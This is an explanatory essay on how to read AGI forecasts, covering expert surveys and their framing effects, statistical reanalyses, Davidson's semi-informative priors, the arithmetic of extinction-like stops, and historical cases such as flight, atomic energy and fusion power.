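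Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest. If they make up two-fifths of the field, they would be about a third of the respondents, and correcting for the shortfall would bring the combined date forward by less than a year. Bias of this kind has far less effect on the date than how AI Impacts asked the questions.

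### Asking for a probability or for a year

AI Impacts asks about every milestone in two ways. Half of the respondents see several time spans and give the probability that AI will reach the milestone within each one. The other half see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each one, give the number of years until AI is that likely to have reached the milestone.

The two forms are logically equivalent. If F(t) is the chance that HLMI arrives within t years, some people were given t and asked for F(t), while others were given F(t) and asked for t. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) published the raw answers, and the two groups' answers describe quite different curves. AI Impacts assigned people to the two forms at random, so in a sample this large the curves should be nearly the same.

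| Question about HLMI in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is it within 10 years? | 10% |
| How likely is it within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is it within 40 years? | 50% |
| How many years until a 10% chance? | 5 |
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 |
| How many years until a 90% chance? | 50 |

Respondents asked for probabilities put even odds 40 years away, while those asked for years put them 20 years away. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, which gave 34 and 17 years, still a factor of two apart. The published date of 2047 gives equal weight to both forms of the question, so it falls between the two groups' dates of 2057 and 2040.

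The same thing had happened in 2016. AI Impacts found that respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years, but those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

In 2019 a separate team, Baobao Zhang and colleagues, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do almost all the tasks humans do. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which reviews earlier surveys, reports that the respondents gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2060. That is close to the 2016 result, but Zhang's team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. Few of them took part, so the change may have been due to chance, and a shift of a decade in such a small sample is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

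Nobody has established why the form of the question matters so much. One possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question mentions. People asked about the chance of AI within 10, 20 and 40 years may take those spans as the natural scale and spread their probability across them. Naming a year for a 90% chance requires imagining that AI almost certainly succeeds, which may make success seem closer. The median answers are all round numbers, as we would expect if most people chose numbers that felt about right instead of reading them off a curve they already had in mind.

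The gap may also arise because people who think HLMI will never arrive can easily write "0%" but have no obvious answer when asked for a year. This can't explain much of the gap for HLMI, because about 85% of the people asked about the next 40 years gave it at least a 10% chance, leaving too few firm disbelievers to double the median. It may matter more for FAOL, which many respondents gave no chance even within 50 years.

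Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate answers. Todd found that experts' recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of progress. So far, that favours the respondents who supplied years, because their dates are earlier. But none of the forecasts whose outcomes are known was about HLMI.

The form of the question does not explain the change between 2022 and 2023. Even the longer of the two estimates from 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than any single date because AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions each time.

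### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to excuse. Because occupations are made up of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, so for any date t,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The respondents instead put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before full automation of labour (FAOL). The median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. In every round that Grace and colleagues analysed, the forecast date for FAOL was more than sixty years after the date for HLMI. Mowshowitz's commentary on the 2023 results, *AI Impacts Survey*, has a section headed "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

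Different people answered the two questions, so few if any individuals contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know why it exists, but they suggest several possible causes.

The HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question did not. This difference is unlikely to explain a drop from a 30% chance to 2%. Respondents would have had to expect a war, a ban or some other disaster to prevent the milestone in about 14 of every 15 cases where it would otherwise have arrived, and few researchers can have been that pessimistic.

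The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before they gave a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. This would bring the hardest cases to mind just before the FAOL question, whereas "every task" in the HLMI question is vague enough for people to overlook the difficult ones. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Three years later, software and mathematics are the fields where AI has advanced most, so these researchers may have overrated the difficulty of work like their own. AI Impacts could test whether the order matters by asking some people to name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date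 for HLMI.

Respondents may also have misread the question. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but the word "automation" suggests workplaces that have already changed. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If many respondents read it that way, the 2116 date is partly a forecast about employers and regulators, and sceptics should not quote it as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks.

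The earlier date gets most of the attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of them gave only HLMI, and one gave both. AI Impacts had started this practice. In *2022 ai expert survey results*, its announcement of the previous round, it led with 37 years until even odds of HLMI and admitted that it was "biasedly" leaving out the answers about FAOL.

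### Combining thousands of answers

Each respondent gives only three points on a curve, so an analyst has to choose how to draw the rest of it and how to combine everyone's curves into one. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to find out which of these choices matter.

Grace and colleagues had drawn the curves with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points but not usually all three. Some fits were terrible. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined result hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

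Pooling the answers about HLMI and FAOL, on the grounds that they are two wordings of the same question, also changed the results a great deal. So did combining people's probabilities by taking the median instead of the mean.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
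| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for even odds of FAOL, a few years earlier than the published 2116.

To see why the mean and the median differ, suppose five researchers give FAOL chances of 0%, 0%, 1%, 10% and 80% by 2040. The mean is 18% and the median is 1%, because one confident person can raise the mean a lot but not the median. Now suppose they give chances of 20%, 90%, 100%, 100% and 100% by 2200. The mean is 82% and the median is 100%, because a single doubter lowers the mean. The median starts below the mean and ends above it, so it makes the group look more certain about the date than the mean does.

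When Adamczewski analysed HLMI and FAOL separately, his method gave nearly the same 50% dates as the original method. The move from 2047 to 2073 must therefore come mostly from pooling the two questions. The choice between mean and median matters more for the early and late parts of the curve, and a dispute about near-term AGI depends on the early part. He had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and only moderate confidence in pooling. His results are best read as a measure of how much the date depends on the analyst, with 2073 no more authoritative than 2047.

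Averaging the years would be far worse. In 2023 the mean answer for even odds of HLMI was 1,310 years, against a median of 20, and for FAOL the mean was 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers. An older poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom shows a milder version of the problem. They defined HLMI as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and let respondents choose any year up to 5000, or "never". Their report, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, gives 2040 as the median year for even odds and 2081 as the mean. Respondents could choose years far in the future but none in the past, which pulls the mean later than the median.

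Researchers also disagree more than a single date suggests. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered near 0% and near 100%. The published charts can make researchers seem to agree more than they do, because the narrow band around the average shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. That band narrows as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much.

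Researchers seem not to realise how divided they are. In 2023 only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and 44% said "not much". Yet among those asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%.

### The AAAI survey on scaling

Sceptics also often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of researchers said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents.

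This is good evidence that, in early 2025, most of these researchers expected AGI to need new ideas. It is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because the question was about the method and did not mention a date. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI within ten years, and thinks that if it fails there is a 40% chance that someone will get there by another route in the same period. Her overall chance of AGI within ten years is

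0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52

A researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea would answer "unlikely" to the AAAI survey's question about scaling up current approaches to reach AGI, whether she thinks AGI is more likely than not within a decade or expects the idea to take a century.

The phrase "current approaches" has also become harder to interpret. A respondent in early 2025 might have meant larger models trained on more text, or might have included the reasoning models that companies had just begun to sell. If a descendant of those reasoning models reached AGI, some of the 76% would have been right about scaling and others wrong, depending on what they had meant by the phrase.

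Surveys about policy are even less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher might want that because she expects AGI in two years, or because she expects it in twenty and thinks society will need all that time to prepare.

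### The dispute over "more than 25 years"

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, polled the AAAI fellows, a group of distinguished researchers. He asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, which he defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This is a higher bar than AGI. Eighty fellows replied.

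| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of the respondents thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded that experts did not consider it a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that if the first three rows had been added together instead of the last two, the headline could have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, even though he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. Bostrom's own expectations would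 have put him in the same category.

The figures in Müller and Bostrom's poll fit that category too. Their median date for AI that could do most professions was 2040, 24 years away in 2016. Anyone who expected superintelligence even two years after that would have had to choose "more than 25 years", as would someone who expected it in 2500. Etzioni had good evidence that AAAI fellows did not expect superintelligence soon, but his poll could not separate those who thought it was a generation away from those who thought it was centuries away.

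The survey also contained no question about risk. Etzioni inferred from the dates the fellows gave that they were unconcerned, but this assumes that nobody needs to worry about anything more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell replied that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change.

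## How a longer span ahead and a longer wait behind change the odds

Etzioni put "more than 25 years" in the same group as "never", and many people in the AGI debate do something similar. Some sceptics go from "AGI is decades away" to "it may well not happen". Some enthusiasts reply that decades of further work make success more certain. Each side is using sound probability theory, because "decades" can mean years still to come or years already spent without success.

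The forecaster from the earlier example gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2034 and an 85% chance by the end of 2060. We can suppose she splits the remaining 15% into 10% for later dates and 5% for "never". Looking further ahead can only raise the chance that AGI arrives within the period, here from 50% to 85%. Waiting longer without AGI lowers the chance that it will ever arrive. Today she puts that chance at 95%. If 2060 ends without AGI, the 85% she gave to earlier dates no longer applies, and 10 of the remaining 15 percentage points are for a later arrival. Her chance of AGI ever arriving is then 10/15, or 67%, though she has learned only that it has not come yet.

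Someone who says today that AGI is decades away is talking about the span ahead. Nobody has yet spent those decades trying and failing to build it, so they are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

### The letter in the desk

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works through a small problem of this kind. You are looking for a letter. Your assistant puts letters in your desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, all equally likely, so each has a 10% chance of holding the letter. You open them one by one.

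We can treat "somewhere else" as two more drawers, each with a 10% chance of holding the letter. After four empty drawers, six equally likely places remain. Four of them are in the desk, so the chance that the letter is there is 4/6, or 67%. The next drawer is one of the six, so its chance is 1/6, or 17%.

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
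| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

In general, if the desk has n drawers and the starting chance that it holds the letter is L, then after i empty drawers

P(in the desk) = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

P(in the next drawer) = L / (n − iL)

The first probability falls as i grows and the second rises, so it can be reasonable to become less hopeful about the whole search and more hopeful about the next step. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist who was right to feel both ways when his dean had said he might phone between 10 and 11 one morning. By half past ten the geneticist increasingly doubted that the call would come, yet he grew more nervous about putting each new bottle of fruit flies to sleep, because a call would interrupt him and the flies would wake up.

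The long-run chance falls only because the searcher had some doubt at the start. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes is certain that a pearl is inside one of six plaster busts, and he stays certain however many busts turn out to be empty. Likewise, a person who is certain that people will build AGI some day should stay certain however long it takes, and this is a good reason to have some doubt from the start.

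The chance of success at the next drawer rises after each failure because the number of drawers is known and one fewer remains. AI researchers do not know how many drawers they have. If the number has no limit, or if they may have to search the same drawer many times, failure can lower the chance of success at the next attempt as well.

### Seventy failed years

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, based a forecast on that second kind of search. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and afterwards heard only how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had built AGI. He then asked what chance that person should give to AGI by some later date.

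In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Every failed year is a reason to think that the chance is low. If the chance for the first year was 1/N, then with Davidson's preferred settings the chance for the next year after n failures is

1 / (N + n)

and the chance of success within the next t years is

t / (N + n − 1 + t)

Davidson's central choice for the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300, based on how long other ambitious projects had taken. The years from 1957 to 2026 count as 70 failures, so the chance for next year is 1 in 370. Over the next ten years it is 10/379, or 2.6%, and over the 74 years to the end of 2100 it is 74/443, or 17%.

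The starting chance matters much more than the failures do.

| Chance in the first year | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Next 10 years | Next 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 72 | 12% | 51% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 8% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 6% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% | 6% |

The top row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an unknown chance from a run of successes or failures. Davidson rejected it for forecasting AGI because it implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten. It is also the source of a popular rule of thumb that something that has lasted 70 years will probably last about another 70. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead, the median further wait after 70 years without AGI is 369 years.

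On Davidson's model, 70 years of failed attempts are only weak evidence that AGI is far off, though people often cite them as a reason to think so. Someone who started with odds of 1 in 300 per year would, in the 1950s, have given AGI about a 3.2% chance of arriving within ten years, and 70 years of failure lower that only to 2.6%. A very low estimate for the next decade therefore has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone had tried, that AGI would take centuries.

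The same holds for the suspicion that AGI is impossible. Davidson calculated how much someone who gave that idea a 20% chance in 1956 should have raised it by 2020. With a first-year chance of success of 1 in 300, the 20% rises only to 23%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 20, which puts the median about twenty years after the start, it rises to 52%. Herbert Simon's generation therefore had good reason to lose confidence, because it expected success within about twenty years, but someone who always expected a long search has hardly any.

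In the model, if 2050 ends without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2100 falls from 17% to 11%. Nearly all of that drop comes from having 50 years left instead of 74. The 24 more years without AGI account for less than one percentage point.

### What Davidson's model leaves out

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also counted trials by growth in the total work of AI researchers and in the computing power of the largest training run. Both had been growing fast, so each year counted as more trials. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He then combined the three, giving a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible.

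| Davidson's results, given no AGI by the end of 2020 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, his central figure for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. If the 8% were spread evenly over the sixteen years, losing five of them would by itself reduce it to about 5.5%, so here too most of the drop comes from the shorter span.

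None of these figures account for how good AI has become. The person in isolation never hears that a machine has written a legal contract or proved a theorem. Davidson listed this as a weakness, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term estimates too high, since AI systems then were clearly nowhere near AGI. In late 2026 the missing evidence supports higher estimates. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, and the best agent succeeds at about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

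A 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years is odds of about 1 to 37. To raise it to 50%, the progress we have seen would have to be about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives within ten years as if it does not. Benchmark scores alone are weak support for so large a factor, because they would also rise in a world where AI stalled at messy work. The case is stronger when all the progress is taken together, since a world in which AGI is several centuries away would probably not have produced machines like these by now. Reasonable people can differ about the factor, but nobody who has followed the past two years should still be at 2.6%. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for such adjustments.

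### Events that could end the effort for good

A longer span raises the chance of success only if people can keep trying to build AGI throughout it. Human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent ban would end those attempts.

Let h be the yearly chance of success, and d the yearly chance of an event that ends the effort permanently. Each year brings success, a permanent stop, or neither, and if neither happens the next year starts from the same position. The chance that success comes first is

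h / (h + d)

For example, a yearly chance d of 0.5% gives a 31% chance of a permanent stop over 74 years if AGI does not arrive first.

| Yearly chance of success | Median wait if nothing stops the effort | Success by 2100 | Success ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | About 10 years | 93% | 93% |
| 2% | About 34 years | 68% | 80% |
| 0.5% | About 138 years | 26% | 50% |

This gives the sceptic's inference some support. A later date makes "never" more likely because a slower search is exposed to disaster for longer. But the effect is modest unless the search is very slow. Moving the median from 10 years to 34 raises the chance of "never" by 13 percentage points if d is 0.5%, and by only about three if d is 0.1%.

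The formula depends only on the ratio of h to d. If part of the risk of a permanent stop comes from AI itself, for example through weapons it helps design, slower progress may lower both h and d and leave the chance of eventual success roughly unchanged.

Most of the events that people expect to hold AI back would delay it rather than stop it permanently. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, considers a recession, a pandemic and a regulatory crackdown. It concludes that a crackdown probably would not prevent progress forever, because AI's military and economic advantages are so large. Even if Taiwan, where nearly all the leading AI chips come from, were invaded, the article expects developers to keep working with the chips they already have while new factories are built elsewhere.

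On this arithmetic, a pause reduces the chance of eventual success much less than a permanent stop does. If h is 2% and d is 0.5%, a complete ten-year halt leaves a 95% chance of reaching the restart, and lowers the chance of eventual success from 80% to 76%. A temporary ban could therefore make a forecast of AGI by 2035 wrong but have little effect on a forecast that it will arrive eventually.

Researchers might also give up. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who can invest in several projects, at most one of which leads to success. It proves that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even if it never does. In the desk example, if opening the first drawer was worth the trouble at a 10% chance, opening the fifth at 17% is too. A run of failures is therefore not necessarily a good reason to stop,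 though real investors run out of money and patience and may stop anyway.

### When the yearly chance changes

So far we have assumed that h stays the same from year to year and that only our estimate of it changes after each failure. Many forecasters expect h itself to change, but they disagree about whether it will rise or fall.

In his 2025 essay, Patel expected the yearly probability of AGI to fall once growth in computing power slowed. He summed this up as "this decade or bust", but by "bust" he meant only this lower probability, and he was "especially bullish on AI over the next decades". These views are consistent because many years with a small chance each can add up to a large chance overall.

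The desk helps to explain why slower growth in computing power would matter so much. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power is a drawer with the same chance of containing AGI. At fourfold growth a year, developers open a drawer about every 20 months. 80,000 Hours thinks that limits on chip manufacturing could cut growth to about 50% a year from 2029, and at that rate a drawer takes nearly six years. A yearly chance of 7% would then drop to about 2%, because developers would open drawers less often, even though each drawer's chance of containing AGI would be the same.

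*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties METR's time horizons to computing power in a similar way. It assumes that their growth rates stay in a fixed ratio, and bases its projections on OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. If computing power grew by 50% a year instead of fourfold, time horizons would then double about once a year instead of every 105 days, as they do now. But the ratio may not be so stable, since growth in AI chip sales has slowed considerably since 2023 while time horizons have kept up their faster pace.

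The yearly chance could also rise. If AI takes over more of the research, each year brings more progress than the last, even with the same number of people. Davidson also found a rise in models where AGI needs several separate achievements. In these models, the yearly chance of finishing is tiny in the early years, when many achievements are missing, then climbs for some decades and slowly declines. When he assumed two achievements instead of one, and kept the same 25% chance of success in the first century, his estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%.

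80,000 Hours argues that the chance of AGI differs between five-year periods, because computing power and the research workforce are growing unusually fast now and will probably grow more slowly from around 2030. In its view, either AI becomes good enough by about 2028–2032 to pay for its own growth and do much of the research, or the yearly chance of AGI falls substantially. Its very rough estimates are 40% for transformative AI in the next few years, 30% for a slower route that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades of ordinary life with better software.

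Three people can agree about the next four years and still have very different views of the century. In the next table, each gives AGI a 7% chance in every year to 2030 and sets the yearly chance of a permanent stop at 0.5%.

| Yearly chance after 2030 | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 2% | 25% | 48% | 74% | 84% |
| Stays at 7% | 25% | 79% | 93% | 93% |
| Rises to 20% | 25% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

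The forecasters differ most around the middle of the century. The second and third would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by then, while the first would give it about even odds.

If the yearly chance of achieving AGI falls fast enough, AGI may never arrive, even if it is possible and nothing ends the effort. If the chance starts at 7% and halves every five years, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 42%, because the later years add almost nothing. In Davidson's basic model the yearly chance also falls, from 1 in 370 to 1 in 371 and so on, but so slowly that success becomes certain given unlimited time. Patel's argument supports a drop to a lower level, but showing that the chance keeps halving would take a further argument, for example that good ideas run out and no new ones replace them.

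### The shapes hidden in published forecasts

Forecasters rarely state a yearly chance, but we can work one out from their dates. In March 2026, Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* divided Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by American presidential term. The forecast gave a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later dates. If the current term ends without such AI, 72 percentage points remain, 35 of them in the next term. That is a 49% chance over four years, or about 15% a year.

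| Forecaster | Milestone | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 11% to January 2029, 15% in the next term, 10% in the one after |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and doubling the rate of scientific progress | 3% to 2029, 6% from then to 2038, 2% after that |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 6% in 2028–2034, 6% in 2035–2045 |

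Ord's row comes from his median of 2038 and his 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Because the milestones differ, only the shapes of the forecasts can be compared, not the levels. Kokotajlo's and Ord's chances rise and then fall, while Alexander's is flat.

Kokotajlo has brought his dates forward since then, and a sharper peak in the next year or two would fit his newer forecasts. But in early 2026 he gave a 24% chance to dates after January 2037, which suggests that people with short timelines don't have to believe AGI will come soon or not at all.

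### Why the median moved

Someone's reason for moving her median for AGI from 5 years away to 30 determines how the move affects the chance that AGI eventually arrives. The next table compares four reasons, again with a 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent stop. The medians leave that risk out.

| What she believes | AGI in the next 10 years | AGI ever | AGI ever, if 30 years pass with no AGI and no permanent stop |
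|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move: 13% a year | 74% | 96% | 96% |
| Nothing for 25 years, then 13% a year | 0% | 85% | 96% |
| 2.3% every year | 20% | 82% | 82% |
| 13% a year for three years, then 1% | 38% | 77% | 67% |
| 13% a year if AGI is possible, but only a 51% chance that it is | 37% | 49% | Under 2% |

A person might hold the second belief because she expects a long, enforced pause. She might hold the third if she thinks that AGI needs an idea nobody has yet, and that such ideas turn up at random. Patel's view in 2025 was close to the fourth, in which a few good years are followed by many poor ones. In these three cases, her chance of AGI ever arriving falls by between 11 and 19 percentage points, entirely because a longer search leaves more time for a disaster to end it. If nothing could end the effort for good, that chance would stay at 100%. If the risk of a permanent stop were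 0.1% a year, it would still be at least 94%.

Only the last belief cuts the chance that AGI ever arrives by about half. With that belief, the median moved because she came to doubt that AGI is possible, and extra time doesn't help if it is impossible. A sceptic who argues from a distant date to "probably never" needs a reason to doubt that AGI is possible, and the main technical objections to present methods are not reasons of this kind.

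The third and last beliefs have the same median, but a thirty-year wait without AGI would leave one unchanged and almost destroy the other. Someone who knows that the chance is 2.3% a year learns nothing from a run of years without AGI, just as a gambler learns nothing about a fair die from a run without a six. But someone who thinks AGI is either impossible or fairly easy learns a lot, because each of those years makes it more likely that AGI is impossible.

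Real forecasters are also unsure of the yearly chance, so the 96% in the last column is too high for anyone who would start to doubt her 13% after three decades of failure. Suppose a forecaster instead thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 7% or 0.5%. She starts with a 72% chance that AGI will ever arrive. After thirty years without AGI or a permanent stop, she thinks the lower figure is much more likely than she did at first, and her chance of AGI ever arriving falls to 55%. After another thirty such years it falls only to 51%, because she is by then nearly certain of the lower figure, which on its own gives a 50% chance.

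## How long hard technical goals have taken, and how many were met

Some hard technical goals were met shortly after experts dismissed them, as with powered flight and atomic energy, but people have chased others for generations without reaching them. Most studies of old technology forecasts find that fewer than half came true on time. People who expect AGI to arrive eventually often cite the successes, which can make it seem that hard technical goals are usually met if people keep working on them.

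### Flight and atomic energy

In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. Few people understood the problem better than Wilbur, but the brothers flew just two years after the remark. The speech is in their published papers, though he was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and some biographies have him saying a thousand years. He made the remark after a summer in which their glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they tested some 200 model wings in a home-made wind tunnel and found that a standard figure they had relied on was wrong.

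In October 1903, after the public failure of a flying machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley, the *New York Times* published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial closer to mockery than to forecasting. It argued that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to evolve flight, mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years". The Wrights flew 69 days later, according to *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, a page from EAA, an American association of aviation enthusiasts.

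The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more serious mistake. He thought he had shown, as completely as anyone can show a physical fact, that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American recalled this when it covered Harry Atwood's 1911 flight from St. Louis to New York. Newcomb had spoken of needing a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, but the Wrights built their aeroplane from spruce and muslin.

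Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, famously said in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". His full sentence limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, left out that condition and said experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

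The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, while walking in London. He dated the idea only to the autumn of 1933, though popular histories put it on the morning after Rutherford's speech. The chain reaction required an element that gives off two neutrons when it absorbs one, and he did not know of any. The patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on particles made of several neutrons stuck together, which nobody had shown to exist, and the device it describes would not have worked. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the reaction he needed, in December 1938. Four years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor.

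Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 would not work, but his doubt was a poor guide to the date, because nobody could have known then that the missing discovery was five years away. A sceptic who is right that today's language models lack something essential is likewise a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. But these cases do not show that expert pessimism is usually wrong, because writers choose cases in which the experts were wrong.

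### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. It is the usual example of a technology that is always a few decades away, though its planners never promised an unconditional date. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's 1976 plan, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, described five levels of effort, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor, a plant that would show that commercial fusion power was practical.

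| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor running | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Basic research only | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slower level II would have cost more overall than levels III and IV because staff and laboratories would have been funded for more years.

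The planners were writing during a funding boom. *Starpower* shows that federal spending on fusion rose from $33 million in 1972 to $166 million in 1976. In 1980, during an energy crisis, Congress passed a law calling for a twenty-year, $20 billion programme. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the group behind the 1976 plan, recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the crisis then eased and the government never carried out the law. By 1985 the Department of Energy had given up the goal of a working reactor by 2000, on the grounds that new energy sources were less urgent (Department of Energy, 1985).

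Congress cut the budget from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997. At 1978 prices, the 1997 budget was worth roughly $100 million, about a sixth of level II's $582 million for that year. Even the Department of Energy's $755 million request for 2027 is worth less after inflation than level II's $303 million for 1978.

The target date for a demonstration fusion reactor slipped by more years than had passed. In 1976 the aggressive plan put the reactor 22 years away. Around 1990 a government panel recommended aiming for 2025, about 35 years away. The Department of Energy kept that date in its budget request for 1996, put a commercial plant at about 2040, and warned that tight budgets might delay both. The government's auditors may have made the best forecast of the period. GAO (1979) told Congress that nobody knew when fusion would become commercially viable and that it would not solve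 the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems.

Dean blames the delay mostly on a lack of funding. In 2004 he wrote that magnetic fusion would probably already have achieved ignition, a reaction that keeps itself hot, if Congress had paid for one experiment proposed around 1990. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and he concedes that the hot gas proved much harder to contain than scientists had hoped.

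The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, partly tests Dean's explanation, because it was funded, through the nuclear weapons budget. In 2004 its builders hoped to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. They did it in December 2022, after eighteen years instead of six. Igniting one pellet is also far from running a power station, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. It seems likely that full funding in 1976 would have brought fusion closer, but that the planners' dates would still have been too early.

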